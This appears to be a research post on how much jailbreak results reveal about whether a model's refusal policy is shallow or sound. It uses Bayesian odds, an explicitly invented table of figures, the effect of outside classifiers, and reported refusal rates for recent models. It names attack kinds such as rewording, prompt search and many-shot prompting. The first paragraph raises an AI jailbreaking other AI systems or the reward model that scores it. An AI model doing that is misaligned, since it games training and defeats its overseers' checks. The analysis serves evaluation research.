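Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, who are optimistic about alignment, reject the idea that jailbreaks show AI to be hard to control. They see a jailbreak as a means of control, since a person uses it to make the model do what that person wants. The discussion under Steven Byrnes's *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023) explains that a human chooses the goal in an ordinary jailbreak and the model complies, but that an AI could also use jailbreaks against other AI systems or against the reward model that scores it during training.

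Their argument separates misuse, where a person directs the model toward harm, from misaligned intent, where the model pursues harm on its own. A strong jailbreak might make a model take a long series of harmful actions without showing that it would have started them on ordinary inputs. Evidence of misaligned intent would have to come from inputs that no one chose in order to produce the behavior. The argument doesn't show that developers control the model, since they trained it to refuse and a stranger's prompt overrode that training. It also leaves open whether the model learned a good rule, because a narrow rule can make a model easy to misuse.

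### How far a success should change one's view

A simple calculation shows how much a successful attack can reveal. Suppose a model has either a shallow safety policy, which depends on surface cues, or a sound but fragile one. By Bayes' rule, observing a success multiplies the odds in favor of a shallow policy by

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{success}\mid\text{shallow})}{\Pr(\text{success}\mid\text{sound but fragile})}$$

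The following figures are invented for illustration and start from even odds. "Success" means the attack reaches an agreed success rate against the model.

| Result | Chance if shallow | Chance if sound but fragile | Probability that the policy is shallow, given the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong search succeeds | 99% | 95% | 51% |
| Strong search fails | 1% | 5% | 17% |
| Plain rewording succeeds | 80% | 20% | 80% |
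| Plain rewording fails | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| Weak search fails | 90% | 95% | 49% |

A strong search succeeds against nearly every model of either kind, so its success raises the probability only from 50% to 51%. If 20 different searches all succeeded, the probability would rise to about 70% if their results were independent, but in practice they wouldn't be, because different searches often exploit the same weakness. One success on the rewording test raises the probability to 80%, because the two kinds of model should respond to it differently.

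The 95% is plausible for systems without special defenses, since modest attacks fool ordinary image classifiers almost every time. The 80% and 20% are less certain because they depend on the rewording keeping the request harmful, removing the cue and adding no pressure to comply, and existing experiments meet these conditions only partly. If a sound model would also answer half of the reworded requests because their purpose had become unclear, the same success would move the probability only to 62%.

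The calculation also leaves out models in which a stronger tendency overrides refusal, as in many-shot prompting. That can happen under either policy, so a many-shot success should hardly change the odds. A model may also combine the two policies, judging weapons requests well but relying on surface cues for fraud. An overall success rate would hide this, so the useful result is which requests the attack succeeded on.

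### What a low rate leaves open

As the table shows, a strong search fails less often than it succeeds, and its failure is more informative, but only if the search really was strong. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends* (2025) finds that attack success depends on how capable the attacking model is compared with its target. More capable models were better attackers, and the success rate fell along a predictable curve as targets became more capable than their attackers. An old attack will therefore tend to look weaker against each new generation of models, whether or not their rule for refusing has improved.

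A filter outside the model makes the product safer, but it can hide most of the evidence about what the model learned. Suppose a separate classifier blocks 95% of the harmful replies that would otherwise get through. In the example above, plain rewording would then succeed against only 4% of shallow models and 1% of sound ones. If the rewording failed, the probability of a shallow policy would fall only to 49%, compared with 20% without the filter.

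Leading developers now rely on such filters. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1, published in autumn 2026, Anthropic reports no evidence of a critical jailbreak. It also says that classifiers guard against dangerous uses of the model's computer security skills, and that they are cautious enough to block some harmless requests too. The result is encouraging for the whole system, but it can't show whether Fable 5.1 itself has a better rule for refusing than earlier models. Filters also complicate the meaning of "jailbreak." When a hacker claimed to have broken Claude Fable 5 soon after its release, Anthropic denied that it was a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. If a prompt got past the model's own refusals but not the classifiers, the two sides could disagree about whether it was a jailbreak.

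*GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026) reports OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Astra, introduced in September 2026. The model refused 91.5% of jailbreak attempts related to computer security, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but repeated attempts would shrink it. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of avoiding refusal, ten attempts would have a 59% chance of at least one success. The real figure would probably be lower, because some requests are much harder to get past the model than others, and a reply that isn't a refusal may still be useless to an attacker.

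Another of OpenAI's results is better evidence about the learned policy. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model handled unsafe requests better than GPT-5.6 Sol, including requests from people trying to break it, and refused fewer harmless ones. A model that had only become more cautious would have refused more harmless requests too. Improvement on both suggests that the model has become better at telling unsafe requests from harmless ones, though it might still do so by using a larger set of cues. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds, about its alignment tests, that finding no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings. A more informative jailbreak report would give results with and without the outside filters, for several numbers of attempts, and separately for plain rewordings and for attacks found by searching for prompts that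 defeat the model.
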